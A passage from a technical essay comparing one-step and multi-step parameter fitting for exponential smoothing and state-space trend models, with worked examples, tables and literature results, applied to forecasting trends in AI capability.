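Refitting and regression agree here, but the refitted fade is wrong for next quarter. If the four-quarter correlation were −0.1, the regression would use −0.1. The closest refitting could get is zero, because the fourth power of a real $\phi$ cannot be negative.

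Comparisons of "direct" and "iterated" forecasts often confuse the effect of how the parameters are fitted with the effect of the forecast formula. McElroy (2015) separated the two effects in *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?*. With the same model and parameter values, computing the $h$-step forecast directly and iterating one-step forecasts give identical results if the past is infinitely long, and almost identical results otherwise. On a monthly series of US clothing sales, the two never differed by more than 0.0002, on a log scale where the data ran from about 7.5 to 8.5. Differences between direct and iterated forecasts therefore come almost entirely from the parameter values. McElroy adds that values fitted at long horizons tend to give more conservative forecasts.

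Kourentzes and Trapero point out that refitting at each distance builds the path from the outputs of $h$ different models, so it can jump from one distance to the next. A forecaster could predict a lower time horizon for early 2030 than for late 2029, although every refitted model has a rising trend. Fitting a single model by the trace avoids this.

### Shrinkage towards a fixed line

Why should multi-step fitting give calmer models? Kourentzes and Trapero explain it as *shrinkage*, a pull on the smoothing weights towards zero. Their argument starts from the model's own formula for the variance of its $h$-step errors. For the local level model it is

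$$\text{MSE}_h \approx \sigma^2\big[1 + (h-1)\alpha^2\big]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the one-step errors. At distance 1 the bracket equals 1 and $\alpha$ matters only through $\sigma^2$. At longer distances the criterion also contains a direct penalty on $\alpha^2$, and the penalty grows with $h$.

Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.25 usually makes the one-step errors larger. At distance 2 the bracket falls from 1.25 to 1.06, so the change reduces the forecast error variance only if the one-step variance rises by less than 18%. At distance 16 the bracket falls from 4.75 to 1.94, so the change reduces the forecast error variance even if the one-step variance doubles. The same formula gives the threshold for each criterion.

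| Criterion, distances up to 16 | Largest rise in one-step variance at which the lower weight still pays |
|---|---|
| One-step error | none |
| Joint path | none |
| Geometric | 1.8× |
| Trace | 2.0× |
| Squared error at distance 16 | 2.5× |
| Cumulative | 2.9× |

Kourentzes and Trapero conclude that the trace shrinks more than $\text{MSE}_h$, because the penalty in the sum is larger. But the sum also contains $h$ copies of $\sigma^2$. Dividing by $h$, which does not move the minimum, leaves a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}(h-1)\alpha^2$, half the penalty in $\text{MSE}_h$.

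In the local linear trend model, a past error enters with weight $\alpha + \beta j$ instead of $\alpha$. At distance 16, $\alpha^2$ then has a coefficient of 15 and $\beta^2$ a coefficient of 1,240. The slope weight $\beta$ therefore shrinks first and fastest, followed by the level weight $\alpha$. When both reach zero, the level and slope never respond to new data, so the model is a fixed straight line. Damping slows this shrinkage because it limits how much an old slope error can accumulate.

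The penalty does not include the starting level or slope, so they do not shrink. Multi-step fitting makes the growth-rate estimate change less readily, but it does not pull the growth rate itself towards zero. For an AI series, the limiting case is a constant doubling time.

Svetunkov and Kourentzes conclude in *Model parameter estimation with trace forecast likelihood* that shrinkage can remove an unneeded component when the model is wrong, but that the weights "overshrink" when the model is right.

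### Where the shrinkage account fails

The variance formula assumes that one-step errors are uncorrelated. This is true at the right parameter values, but shrinkage moves the parameters away from those values. A weight that is too low makes the estimated level lag behind the data, so the errors come in runs with the same sign. These runs add up over a long forecast, and the formula does not account for them.

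For the local level model, the correct calculation is short. An $h$-step error has three sources: the noise in the future observation, the $h$ random steps the level takes in between, and the mistake about today's level. Only the mistake about today's level depends on $\alpha$, and its variance is

$$V(\alpha) = \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_\eta^2 + \alpha^2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$$

which does not contain $h$. The best weight is therefore the same at every distance. The table takes both variances to be 1, which makes the right weight 0.618.

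| Weight $\alpha$ | True error variance, 1 step | True error variance, 16 steps | Shrinkage formula, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 2.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 21.3 | 7.3 |

The formula is exact at the right weight but badly wrong elsewhere. It makes a weight of 0.1 look more than twice as good as the right weight, when 0.1 is actually worse. McElroy and Wildi numerically checked a case with a true weight of 0.2, and the optimum stayed at 0.2 for every forecast distance from 1 to 10. So with a correct model and a long series, multi-step fitting does not shrink the weight.

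Fitting by multi-step errors makes the estimated weight less precise. Using a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.618 raises the error variance by 20% at one step but by only 3% at sixteen, so the sixteen-step criterion is nearly flat and chance can move its minimum a long way. Chevillon gives a result by G. C. Tiao and D. Xu for this model: the sampling variance of the weight estimated at distance $h$ is $1 + (h-1)(1-\theta^2)$ times the one-step value, with $\theta = 1-\alpha$. For a weight of 0.618 and a distance of 16, the variance is nearly 14 times the one-step value.

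Short series do show shrinkage in simulations even when the model is right, partly because of how the starting values are treated. Kourentzes and Trapero fit the starting level and slope as extra parameters, by the same criterion as the weights. A fixed line then gets its level and slope from the same observations it forecasts, while a responsive model relies on earlier ones. Fitting the starting values reverses the ranking on the six points. It gives four three-step errors instead of two, with a mean square of 0.075 for the straight line, 0.5 for the random walk with drift and 1.25 for the smooth trend. The line now has a slope of 1.7 and forecasts 20.4 for period 14.

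The advantage is just as large when the line is the wrong model. For 20 points from a random walk with drift whose steps have a variance of 1, the expected mean squared error at one step is 0.9 for the true model and 1.3 for the fitted line. At eight steps it is 3.5 for the true model and 0.85 for the line, so the criterion will usually pick the line. With the diffuse start, each forecast uses only earlier data, and the true model has the smallest expected error at every distance. If the slope weight collapses under multi-step fitting, a forecaster should check how the program sets its starting values before interpreting the result.

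If the model is wrong, the estimate converges to the value that gives the smallest error at the chosen distance. McElroy and Wildi call this the *pseudo-true value*, and it can change with distance. In their fits to 197 readings of a chemical concentration, the implied level weight was 0.30 at distance 1, 0.20 at distance 2 and 0.16 at distance 3. Chevillon reports that Tiao and Xu, who had fitted the same model to the same data, got a weight of exactly zero at distance 15, which makes the forecast a plain average.

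Long-range fitting can also make the model more responsive to changes in growth. McElroy and Wildi took a smooth trend with noise, where the slope variance was a tenth of the noise variance, and calculated the best fit of a model with a drifting slope but no noise term. Their results imply a slope weight of 0.15 at distance 1 and 0.25 at distance 10. Shrinkage is common, but it depends on how the model is wrong, and the variance formula alone cannot predict it.

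### Why the joint path gives the one-step answer

Svetunkov and Kourentzes propose a likelihood for the whole path as the remedy for overshrinking. It removes the penalty completely when the model is right, and two steps are enough to see why. Let $c = \alpha + \beta$. The two-step error is the second one-step error plus $c$ times the first, so the covariance matrix of the path is

$$\sigma^2\begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 + c^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

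Its determinant is $\sigma^4(1 + c^2 - c^2) = \sigma^4$, so the smoothing weights cancel and only the one-step variance remains. At horizon $h$ the determinant is $\sigma^{2h}$, because each forecast error, given the earlier ones, adds only one new one-step error. The geometric criterion leaves out the covariances, so its corresponding value is $\sigma^4(1 + c^2)$, which keeps part of the penalty.

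A related problem arises in training neural networks. *Quadratic Direct Forecast for Training Multi-Step Time-Series Forecast Models* criticises the usual training objective for treating each future step as a separate and equally important task. It proposes a weighting matrix with off-diagonal terms to account for the dependence between steps.

When the model is wrong, the joint criterion can differ from the one-step criterion, but not in a way that favours good long-range forecasts. The determinant measures what remains of each one-step error after a regression on the earlier errors in the path. If the errors come in predictable runs, the criterion leaves out the predictable part, even though the model's forecasts never use that predictability. In the example where the correct weight is 0.618, using 0.3 instead raises the one-step variance by 20% but the two-step joint criterion by the equivalent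 of only 11% per step.

Short series limit the joint criterion further, because its determinant is zero for every parameter value unless there are at least as many starting dates as steps in the path. Twenty quarterly points allow paths of at most nine quarters, and the six-point series allows at most two steps. In the six-point series, the three available paths are the same for every undamped model, so the joint criterion cannot choose between those models either.

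## Why the two fits can disagree about the far future

The one-step and multi-step fits can differ by chance in a short series, but in a long one they differ only if the trend model is wrong. Cox worked out the classic case in 1961, applying exponential smoothing, which treats every change in the level as permanent, to a series whose changes die away.

### Surprises that fade

Suppose a forecaster knows the trend line of a quarterly series exactly. Each quarter, a fraction $\phi$ of the series' departure from the line remains, and a new shock arrives. With $\phi = 0.8$, a departure of one doubling leaves an expected 0.8 doublings next quarter and 0.11 after ten quarters. But the forecaster uses a local level model for the departures, estimating today's departure by exponential smoothing with weight $\lambda$ and adding the whole estimate to the line at every future date.

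Let $a = 1 - \lambda$, and measure the error variance $h$ quarters ahead in units of the departures' own variance. Then

$$V_h = 1 + \frac{\lambda(1+a\phi)}{(2-\lambda)(1-a\phi)} - \frac{2\phi^h\lambda}{1-a\phi}$$

The 1 is the variance of the future departure. The middle term is the variance of the forecaster's estimate, which adds to the error. The last term reduces the error to the extent that today's departure persists until the forecast date, and it is the only term that depends on $h$.

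One quarter ahead, the estimate is strongly correlated with the future departure, so following the departures closely reduces the error. The best weight is $(3\phi - 1)/2\phi$, or 0.875, which gives an error variance of 0.40. Ten quarters ahead, the same weight still adds 0.95 for the estimate's variance, but the correlation subtracts only 0.21. The error variance is 1.74, compared with 1.00 for a forecast from the line alone.

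| Quarters ahead | Share of departure left | Error variance with weight 0.875 | Best weight at this distance | Error variance with best weight | Error variance of the true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.875 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1.15 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.74 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
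| 16 | 0.03 | 1.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best weight falls to zero between three and four quarters ahead. In general, the best weight for a forecast h quarters ahead is above zero only if $4\phi^h > 1 + \phi$. One quarter ahead, this requires $\phi$ above 1/3, which is Cox's limit below which exponential smoothing cannot predict the series' local variations. If departures fade slowly, so that $\phi$ is near 1, the rule requires about half of today's departure to survive until the forecast date. Carrying a departure forward in full leaves an error equal to the part that fades, which is smaller than the error from ignoring the departure only if more than half of it survives. Ten quarters ahead, $\phi$ must exceed 0.93, which is a half-life of nine and a half quarters.

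*Robustness of Maximum-Likelihood-Estimates for Multistep Predictions* (Tiao and Xu, 1993) extends Cox's argument to a wider class of series. Chevillon reports two of its bounds. As the distance grows, the error variance of the one-step fit climbs towards twice that of the refitted weight (the limit is 1.95 times when $\phi = 0.8$). The refitted weight never does more than a third worse than the true model, at least when the departures are positively correlated in the way assumed here. Refitting therefore removes most of the extra error at long distances, but a model in which departures fade would do better at every distance, noticeably so two to four quarters ahead.

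Suppose an AI model comes out one doubling above the line after a period when the series was on it. The one-step fit raises the forecast for every later quarter by 0.875 doublings. That is about right for the next quarter, but ten quarters out it is too high by 0.77 doublings, a factor of 1.7. The ten-step fit leaves the forecast unchanged, which makes it about 7% too low ten quarters out.

The effect is larger when it is the growth rate that departs from its long-run value, because errors in growth add up. The formula for $V_h$ still applies with three changes. The 1 becomes the variance of the average departure over the forecast period, which is 0.54 at ten quarters if $\phi$ is 0.8. The average share of today's departure that survives over that period replaces $\phi^h$, and the whole expression is multiplied by $h^2$. If growth is now a quarter of a doubling per quarter above its long-run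 rate, and 0.8 of the excess remains after each quarter, the excess will add an expected 0.9 doublings over ten quarters. A one-step fit forecasts 2.2, because it adds 0.875 of today's excess to every future quarter without letting it fade. Averaged over all departures, the one-step fit's error variance at ten quarters is 47% higher than that of a forecast that keeps growth at its long-run rate. From eight quarters onwards, the best weight on departures in growth is zero.

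### Surprises that last

The opposite mistake is to discount permanent departures. Suppose the departures follow a random walk with a step variance of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the forecaster carries the latest value forward, and the error ten steps ahead is the sum of ten future steps, which has a variance of 10. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the estimate also lags behind the series. The lag adds a variance of $a^2/(1-a^2) = 0.81/0.19$, or about 4.3, where $a = 1-\lambda$, so the total is about 14.3.

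In this case a release one doubling above the line is a lasting gain, but the slow model raises its forecast by only a tenth of a doubling, and it needs seven observations at the new level to close half the gap. This lag adds 4.3 to the error variance at every horizon, so it matters a great deal one quarter ahead (5.3 with the lag, 1 without), less at ten quarters (14.3 and 10) and little at forty (44.3 and 40). A model with a weight of zero never moves off the line and does much worse. If the series has been wandering for 20 quarters since it was last on the line, that model's error variance ten quarters ahead is 30.

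A forecaster who cannot tell whether departures fade or last might choose a weight in between. At ten quarters, a weight of 0.2 does 39% worse than the best weight if departures fade by 0.8 and 18% worse if they are permanent. One-step errors help little with the choice because they are nearly the same for different weights. When departures fade by 0.8, the one-step error variance is 0.400 with the weight that would be right for a random walk and 0.395 with the best weight.

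### Slow and fast movements

Statisticians can break the quarter-to-quarter changes in a series into waves of different lengths, much as a sound breaks into tones. The one-step likelihood approximately compares the strength the model implies for each wave with its strength in the data, weighting all frequencies equally. Waves longer than 20 quarters cover only a tenth of the frequency range, so they have little influence on the fit.

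Multi-step errors weight the waves differently. If the forecast repeats the last observation, the error $h$ quarters ahead is the sum of $h$ changes. Fast waves mostly cancel in that sum, while slow ones accumulate. A wave of length $p$ enters the error variance with weight

$$\frac{\sin^2(\pi h/p)}{\sin^2(\pi/p)}$$

which is 1 for every wave when $h = 1$. The table applies this to Cox's case with $\phi = 0.8$. Strength is relative to the variance of the new shocks.

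| Length of wave | True strength | Strength in the one-step fit | Weight in a ten-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than any data | 0 | 0.84 | 100 |
| 40 quarters | 0.41 | 0.84 | 81 |
| 20 quarters | 0.83 | 0.85 | 41 |
| 10 quarters | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 quarters | 1.22 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 2 quarters | 1.23 | 1.39 | 0 |

For cycles of 20 quarters or less, the fitted model is within about 20% of the truth, because over that range the series looks much like a random walk. Departures from trend never accumulate in the true series, but this shows only in the slowest cycles, where the fitted model is badly wrong. One-step fitting gives this error very little weight, while ten-step fitting gives it most of the weight.

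Haywood and Tunnicliffe Wilson (1997), in *Fitting Time Series Models by Minimizing Multistep‐ahead Errors*, fitted models by minimising multi-step errors in the frequency domain. McElroy and Wildi show with a general formula that the way changes add up to levels enters the error at every horizon except one step ahead. They also cite an early application by Gersch and Kitagawa (1983), who fitted trend models with a 12-step version of the likelihood and got much smoother trends than usual.

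Proietti works out what happens to the local level model as the forecast distance grows without limit. If the series always returns to a fixed level, the weight goes to zero and the forecast becomes the plain average, as in Cox's case. If some changes are permanent, the weight settles at a positive value that reflects how persistent they are. At long distances, however, the criterion relies on a narrow band of low frequencies, which hold little information in any series, and it becomes flat. The best parameters do not always settle either. McElroy and Wildi calculated them for a series with a 60-period cycle and two simple models that could not reproduce it. The values kept changing with distance up to ten steps, the furthest they tried.

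### Italian output, fitted several ways

Proietti applied these ideas to the logarithm of Italy's quarterly gross domestic product from about 1970 to 2000, using a local level model with a fixed slope. The maximum likelihood estimate of the noise variance was practically zero, so the trend ran through every observation and the model reduced to a random walk with drift. The one-step errors were clearly autocorrelated, in a wave-like pattern that suggested a business cycle, which the model had no term for.

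When the model was fitted by multi-step errors, the noise variance grew with the forecast distance, relative to the variance of the level steps, with a bend in the curve at five quarters. At that distance the weight on a new surprise was roughly a third, whereas maximum likelihood gave 1. What the model now labelled noise swung by up to about 2% of output and looked much more like a cycle than like independent errors. A one-step fit must put the cycle into the trend, because a recession this quarter usually continues into the next, and noise that lasts one quarter cannot describe that. At five quarters much of the recession is over, so the fit can treat it as noise. Proietti does not score forecasts of Italian output, so this example shows how far the two fits can diverge but not which predicts better.

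He also proposes a way to emphasise slow movements without any multi-step errors. In this *local likelihood*, the forecaster keeps the wave-by-wave comparison but chooses the weights directly:

$$\log L = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j\left[\ln g_j + \frac{I_j}{g_j}\right]$$

Here $I_j$ is the measured strength of wave $j$ in the changes, $g_j$ is the strength the model implies, and $w_j$ is the weight. With every weight equal to 1, this is approximately the ordinary one-step likelihood. Proietti set the weight to 0 for waves shorter than a cutoff and to 1 for the rest. The weights here do not depend on the model, whereas in multi-step fitting the model's forecast formula determines them, so they change as the parameters change.

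When the fit included all waves, the trend again ran through every observation for both Italian and American output. When it included only waves longer than two years, both estimated trends were smoother. The American estimate changed gradually as Proietti moved the cutoff, but the Italian one depended heavily on a single wave of about 12 quarters. This problem would be worse for AI series, because twenty quarterly changes contain only two measurable waves longer than two years, with lengths of 20 and 10 quarters.

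In *leave-one-out cross-validation*, another way to fit the model, the forecaster hides one observation, estimates it from all the others, and repeats this for every observation. Proietti found that it behaves much like one-step fitting, and on Italian output it gave the same estimate as maximum likelihood.

In Cox's case, the best estimate of a missing value in a random walk gives each neighbour a weight of 0.5. If departures instead shrink to 0.8 of their size each quarter, the best weights are 0.488, and using 0.5 raises the error variance by only 0.2%. Filling gaps can therefore barely distinguish permanent departures from fading ones, although the two imply very different forecasts ten quarters out. A rolling-origin test scored at the forecast distance of interest avoids this weakness, if the series is long enough to run it.

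### The wrong kind of trend

Multi-step fitting does not always make a wrong model forecast well. Proietti generated series from a random walk plus a 16-quarter cycle and fitted the smooth trend model, which cannot represent a one-off step in the level. As the forecast distance grew, the multi-step estimates converged on a fixed straight line. The forecasts were poor, even when most of the movement came from the random walk.

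He compares against the best possible forecast, however, so the result does not mean that one-step fitting would have done better. A simpler version without the cycle lets us compare the two fits directly. Suppose the series is a random walk with constant drift and a step variance of 1, and the forecaster fits a smooth trend with noise.

| Model and fit | Weight on the level | Error variance, 1 step | Error variance, 10 steps |
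|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with known drift | 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Smooth trend fitted by one-step errors | 0.69 | 1.3 | 39 |
| Smooth trend fitted by ten-step errors | 0.14 | 3.9 | 16 |

The one-step fit treats part of each level step as a change in growth and extrapolates it for ten quarters, which nearly quadruples the error variance. The ten-step fit cuts the extra error by more than three quarters, but only by responding so slowly to new data that it lags well behind the series. For forecasts 40 steps ahead, the best level weight is about 0.035 and the best slope weight is under 0.001. Even with these weights, the error variance is 67, compared with 40 for the random walk. Closing that gap requires adding level steps to the model, because no fitting rule can close it.

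A forecaster who picks the smooth trend for an AI series because its curve looks sensible has ruled out one-off gains in advance.

### Which fit each kind of error favours

Chevillon's survey lists three main kinds of model error that favour multi-step methods: a mistake about whether the series wanders permanently (its *order of integration*), unmodelled autocorrelation in the errors, and shifts in the level. He adds that the last two can describe the same thing. Classifying model errors by their effects on the far-future forecast gives finer categories.

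| What the model gets wrong | Effect on the one-step fit | Better fit for the far future |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | One-step |
| Departures from trend fade, but the model keeps them | Follows them too closely | Multi-step |
| The model has a fading term but no measurement noise | Makes departures fade too fast | Multi-step |
| One freak reading | Distorts the estimated persistence | Multi-step |
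| The level takes steps, but the model moves only the slope | Mistakes steps for changes in growth | Multi-step, though both are poor |
| Growth changes once and the change lasts | Adapts fairly quickly | One-step |
| Growth changes and then returns | Extrapolates the burst | Multi-step |

The row on measurement noise is another case where multi-step fitting makes the forecast respond more to new data. Suppose that departures fade by a factor of 0.8 each quarter, that independent measurement noise doubles the variance of the readings, and that the forecaster's model includes a fade factor but no noise. The correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.4, so a one-step fit sets the fade factor to 0.4. Four quarters ahead, the forecast retains 0.4⁴, or about 3%, of today's reading. The correct share is 20%, half of 0.8⁴. Fitting to four-quarter-ahead forecasts instead gives a factor of 0.67,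 which retains the right share. McElroy and Wildi prove in general that the fitted factor approaches the true one as the forecast distance grows and the effect of the noise disappears.

Outliers affect the estimates through the same correlation. Chevillon describes an example from the statistician Daniel Peña, in which one outlier in the level produces a large change up followed by a large change down. Suppose that 20 quarterly changes have a variance of 1 and a true persistence of 0.5, and that one reading is too high by 4. The product of the two false changes is −16, which outweighs the sum of the other products of adjacent changes, so the one-step estimate of persistence is about −0.1. An estimate from changes two quarters apart leaves out that product and is about 0.3. Both estimates are too low, but the one-step estimate also has the wrong sign.

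Autocorrelation can favour multi-step methods without any such accident. Chevillon and Hendry (2004), in *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes*, studied series in which growth receives a new shock every period and the level also contains noise. The noise makes successive changes negatively correlated, since a reading that is too high makes one change too large and the next too small. Their forecasting model regressed each value on the previous one, which left out that correlation and required estimating whether the series wanders permanently. With 25 observations and forecasts four steps ahead, iterating this regression gave a mean squared error up to 2.2 times that of regressing directly on the value four steps back. The gap was largest when the noise dominated and the drift was small but not zero. When the model was reasonably close to the truth,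 iterating was more accurate.

Each shock in Chevillon and Hendry's model lasts one period, so it amounts to a step in the level, although they interpret the shocks as changes in the growth rate, such as turning points in the business cycle. A local level model with a fixed slope describes their series exactly, including the noise, so using it leaves no neglected correlation. Their result is more a reason to avoid plain regressions on noisy AI series than a reason to avoid one-step fitting of a state-space model.

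### Breaks in the growth rate

Published findings conflict on whether direct multi-step regressions or iterated one-step forecasts do better after a break, such as a lasting change in growth. Chevillon (2016), in *Multistep Forecasting in the Presence of Location Shifts*, used theory, simulations and economic data for the G7 countries. He found that direct regressions are relatively robust to breaks in a series' average and that their advantage grows with the forecast distance. Hännikäinen, in *Multi-step forecasting in the presence of breaks*, found that iterated forecasts typically do best in unstable conditions, especially when the breaks are small. The size of the break may explain some of the difference, because a small break does little harm to an iterated forecast, while the direct regression's estimates are still less precise. Hännikäinen also found that the type and timing of the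 break matter.

The timing of a change in growth matters for trend models too. Suppose an AI series has 24 quarterly points, grows by half a doubling a quarter up to the 16th, and then by a full doubling a quarter. Eight one-step errors fall after the change, and they favour a model that adapts. As in the six-point series, an eight-step criterion has no error yet from a forecast made after the change. Its errors from earlier forecasts give almost no information about how fast to adapt, because no choice of parameters could have predicted the change. Any noise in the earlier data then makes the criterion favour a stiff model.

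For the next 16 quarters, extrapolating the latest rate gives a forecast of 16 doublings, while extrapolating the average rate over the whole series gives 10.8. If the new rate lasts, the latest-rate forecast is exactly right and the average-rate forecast is 5.2 doublings too low. If growth goes straight back to the old rate, the series gains only 8 doublings, so the latest-rate forecast is 8 too high and the average-rate forecast is 2.8 too high. The latest-rate forecast has the smaller expected squared error only if the chance that the new rate lasts is above about two in three. A forecaster can hardly estimate that chance from a series with one break, whichever way they fit the model.

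## What simulations and forecasting trials on other data found

Most published trials of multi-step methods compare a direct regression with an iterated one-step model. The two differ in both fitting rule and forecast equations, so either could explain why one forecasts better. A forecaster who has already chosen a state-space trend model needs trials that change only the fitting rule. Fewer trials do this, and some of them use a single series.

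### Simulations with a known answer

In a simulation, the experimenter sets the true parameter values and can compare each fitting rule's estimates with them. Tiao and Xu derived how much less precise the estimated smoothing weight becomes when it is fitted to errors further ahead. They also ran simulations and found that fitting to errors many steps ahead tends to push the estimate towards zero.

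A larger experiment used 500 artificial series from each of two models. The first was a local level model with a smoothing weight of 0.2. In the second, part of each change repeats in the next period. This corresponds to a weight of 1.6, so a surprise of one unit raises all later forecasts by 1.6. The experiment compared fitting by one-step errors with fitting by four multi-step criteria: the squared error at a single distance, the trace, the geometric version and the cumulative error. Samples ranged from 20 to 5,000 observations, and forecast distances from 10 to 200 periods.

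When the fitted model was correct, the estimates from every criterion approached the true weight as the sample grew, but the one-step fit was the least biased and the most precise. The bias of the other four criteria grew with the forecast distance. Of these, the geometric criterion did best and fitting at a single distance did worst. For the second kind of series, the estimates at distance 200 were still biased with 5,000 observations.

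The ranking changed when the fitted model included a slope that the data did not need. In small samples, the one-step fit sometimes gave the slope a positive weight, while the multi-step fits at distance 50 reached the correct value of zero with much less data.

The experiment evaluated parameters, not forecasts, but for the first model it is easy to calculate how much each kind of mistake worsens the forecasts. The table compares the effect of setting the level weight to half its true value with the effect of adding an unnecessary slope weight of 0.02.

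| Mistake (true level weight 0.2, no slope) | Rise in error variance, 1 step ahead | 16 steps ahead | 50 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level weight of 0.1 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Slope weight of 0.02 | 5% | 64% | 272% |

A biased level weight and an unneeded slope do equal harm to forecasts one step ahead. Far ahead, the biased weight hardly matters, but the unneeded slope makes the forecast much worse. Multi-step fitting tends to underestimate the level weight and reliably removes the unneeded slope, so it suits long-range forecasting if the growth rate is constant. Neither simulated model had a drifting growth rate, so the experiment doesn't show how often multi-step fitting removes slope variance that should be kept.

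Multi-step fitting does not remove every needless parameter either. The experiments also included a model with a term for the persistence of growth, whose true value was zero for the first kind of series. On small samples, the multi-step fits mostly made this term negative, wrongly implying that slow growth tends to follow fast growth. The one-step fit did not have this problem.

### Theory for models that are somewhat wrong

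*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to forecast linear systems that always return to a fixed average: iterating a one-step model, direct regression, and refitting the model using its errors at every forecast distance up to a limit.

If the model is right, the avoidable part of the forecast error shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size for all three methods. It is smallest for one-step fitting, whose estimates are already efficient. The refitted model comes next, because refitting brings in the noise of several periods at once. The direct regression has the largest avoidable error, because it also has more coefficients to estimate and doesn't use the fact that one mechanism links all the forecast distances.

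The direct regression's extra error depends on how long departures last. By their formulas, its avoidable error five periods ahead is about 23 times that of the one-step model if half of a departure remains after each period, but only a third more if nine tenths remain. In the simplest systems, the difference disappears as departures become permanent, which is the case closest to a trending series.

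When the model is wrong and data are unlimited, the order reverses. The direct regression can use any coefficient at each distance, so it does at least as well as the other two. The refitted model gives the best forecast path its equations can produce, while the one-step fit gives one of those paths without regard to long-range accuracy. In one example, a system has two hidden components, one feeding the other, that each keep 0.9 of their value per period. The forecaster observes only one of them, with noise. The one-step fit estimates a persistence of 0.99, so its forecast for twenty periods ahead carries forward 80% of today's reading, when the right share is 37%.

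Their simulations gave the same two orderings, including for a non-linear system with 300 observations and distances of 5 to 25 periods. But the modelling mistake in all of them was to treat a noisy, partial reading as the full state of the system. Like Chevillon and Hendry's regressions, the simulations therefore provide little evidence about a state-space model, which already includes the noise.

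Forecasters rarely know whether their model is wrong enough to matter. González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, study this problem for vector autoregressions, which predict several series from their own and each other's recent values. They assume that the model error falls as the sample grows, at a rate that keeps it about as large as the sampling error, so even a very long sample leaves some doubt about whether the iterated or the direct forecast is better. Their criterion estimates the forecast risk of both for each number of lags and each degree of shrinkage, and picks the combination with the lowest estimate.

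They tested it on 5,000 simulated samples of seven series that resemble American economic data. The table gives their results for forecasts six periods ahead with 500 observations. Each figure is the reduction in forecast risk compared with a direct regression without shrinkage, in the authors' units, so higher is better.

| Model error | Iterated one-step | Direct | Chosen by the criterion | Samples in which it chose direct |
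|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 212 | 215 | 9% |
| Mild | 95 | 102 | 101 | 61% |
| Stronger | 45 | 86 | 81 | 91% |

Using González-Casasús and Schorfheide's criterion to choose between one-step likelihood and multi-step fitting loses little accuracy when the model is right and gains a good deal when it is clearly wrong. When the model is mildly wrong, the two procedures forecast about equally well, and the criterion picks the better one only slightly more often than chance would. González-Casasús and Schorfheide also tested the usual Bayesian routine of choosing one model by its likelihood and using it at every forecast horizon. Six periods ahead, this routine beat their criterion when there was no model error, but it usually did worse when there was, sometimes by a wide margin.

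Shrinkage towards a simple model helped both one-step and multi-step fitting, and choosing its strength well often narrowed the gap between them. A sensible prior may provide some of the benefit expected from multi-step fitting. But the smallest sample in these experiments had 130 observations, several times as many as an AI series has.

### A contest over 170 American series

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods for forecasting macroeconomic time series*, ran the largest of these comparisons on real data. They used 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, construction, interest rates and prices. For each series, they compared a direct regression with an iterated autoregression, a model that predicts a series from its own recent values. Starting in 1979 for most series, they re-estimated both models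 every month on the data up to then and forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead.

The table gives the average ratio of the direct forecast's mean squared error to the iterated forecast's. Above 1, the iterated one-step model wins.

| Series and number of lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 4 lags | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All, 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
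| Prices, wages and money, 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money, 12 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Everything else, 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Everything else, 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Theory at the time tended to favour direct forecasts, because short autoregressions are almost certainly wrong. In the data, the extra estimation error of direct forecasts usually outweighed their protection against a wrong model, and more so at longer horizons. Among eight variants, the best forecast was an iterated one for 70% of the series at three months and 81% at two years. When the forecasting period was split in two as a check, the direct forecasts did slightly better in the second half, when there was more data to estimate them.

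Prices, wages and money are the exception, for a reason that matters for state-space models. For clothing prices, the model that Marcellino and colleagues fitted is almost exactly a local level model for the inflation rate, with a smoothing weight of about 0.07. Such a model puts only a quarter of its weight on the latest four months and 58% on the latest twelve. An autoregression with four lags cannot reproduce this weighting, and the direct regression partly makes up for that. With twelve lags, the iterated model can approximate the weighting tolerably well, and the advantage of the direct forecast disappears.

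A state-space model has a noise term and produces those slowly declining weights with a single parameter. So a local level model, fitted by one-step errors, would probably have removed most of the problem for the one group of series on which direct forecasts were clearly better.

*Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, by Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, uses the same 170 series. Its theory and simulations favour iterated forecasts when estimation error is the main worry, as it is with small samples and long horizons. Direct forecasts may do better when the model gets the dynamics wrong. An AI forecaster has a small sample, a long horizon and very likely the wrong dynamics, so both findings apply.

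### Trials that refit the same model

Kourentzes and Trapero fitted the same exponential smoothing equations to a supermarket chain's product sales, first by one-step errors and then by multi-step errors. They report that the multi-step fits improved accuracy and lowered costs. A single model fitted by the trace did only slightly worse than separate fits for each distance. They also cite an older trial by Hyndman and colleagues (2002) that compared several fitting rules for exponential smoothing. The best rule averaged the errors one to three steps ahead, although the forecasts went up to 18 periods out. This suggests that the fitting distance need not match the forecast distance, and that lengthening it modestly may capture much of the gain.

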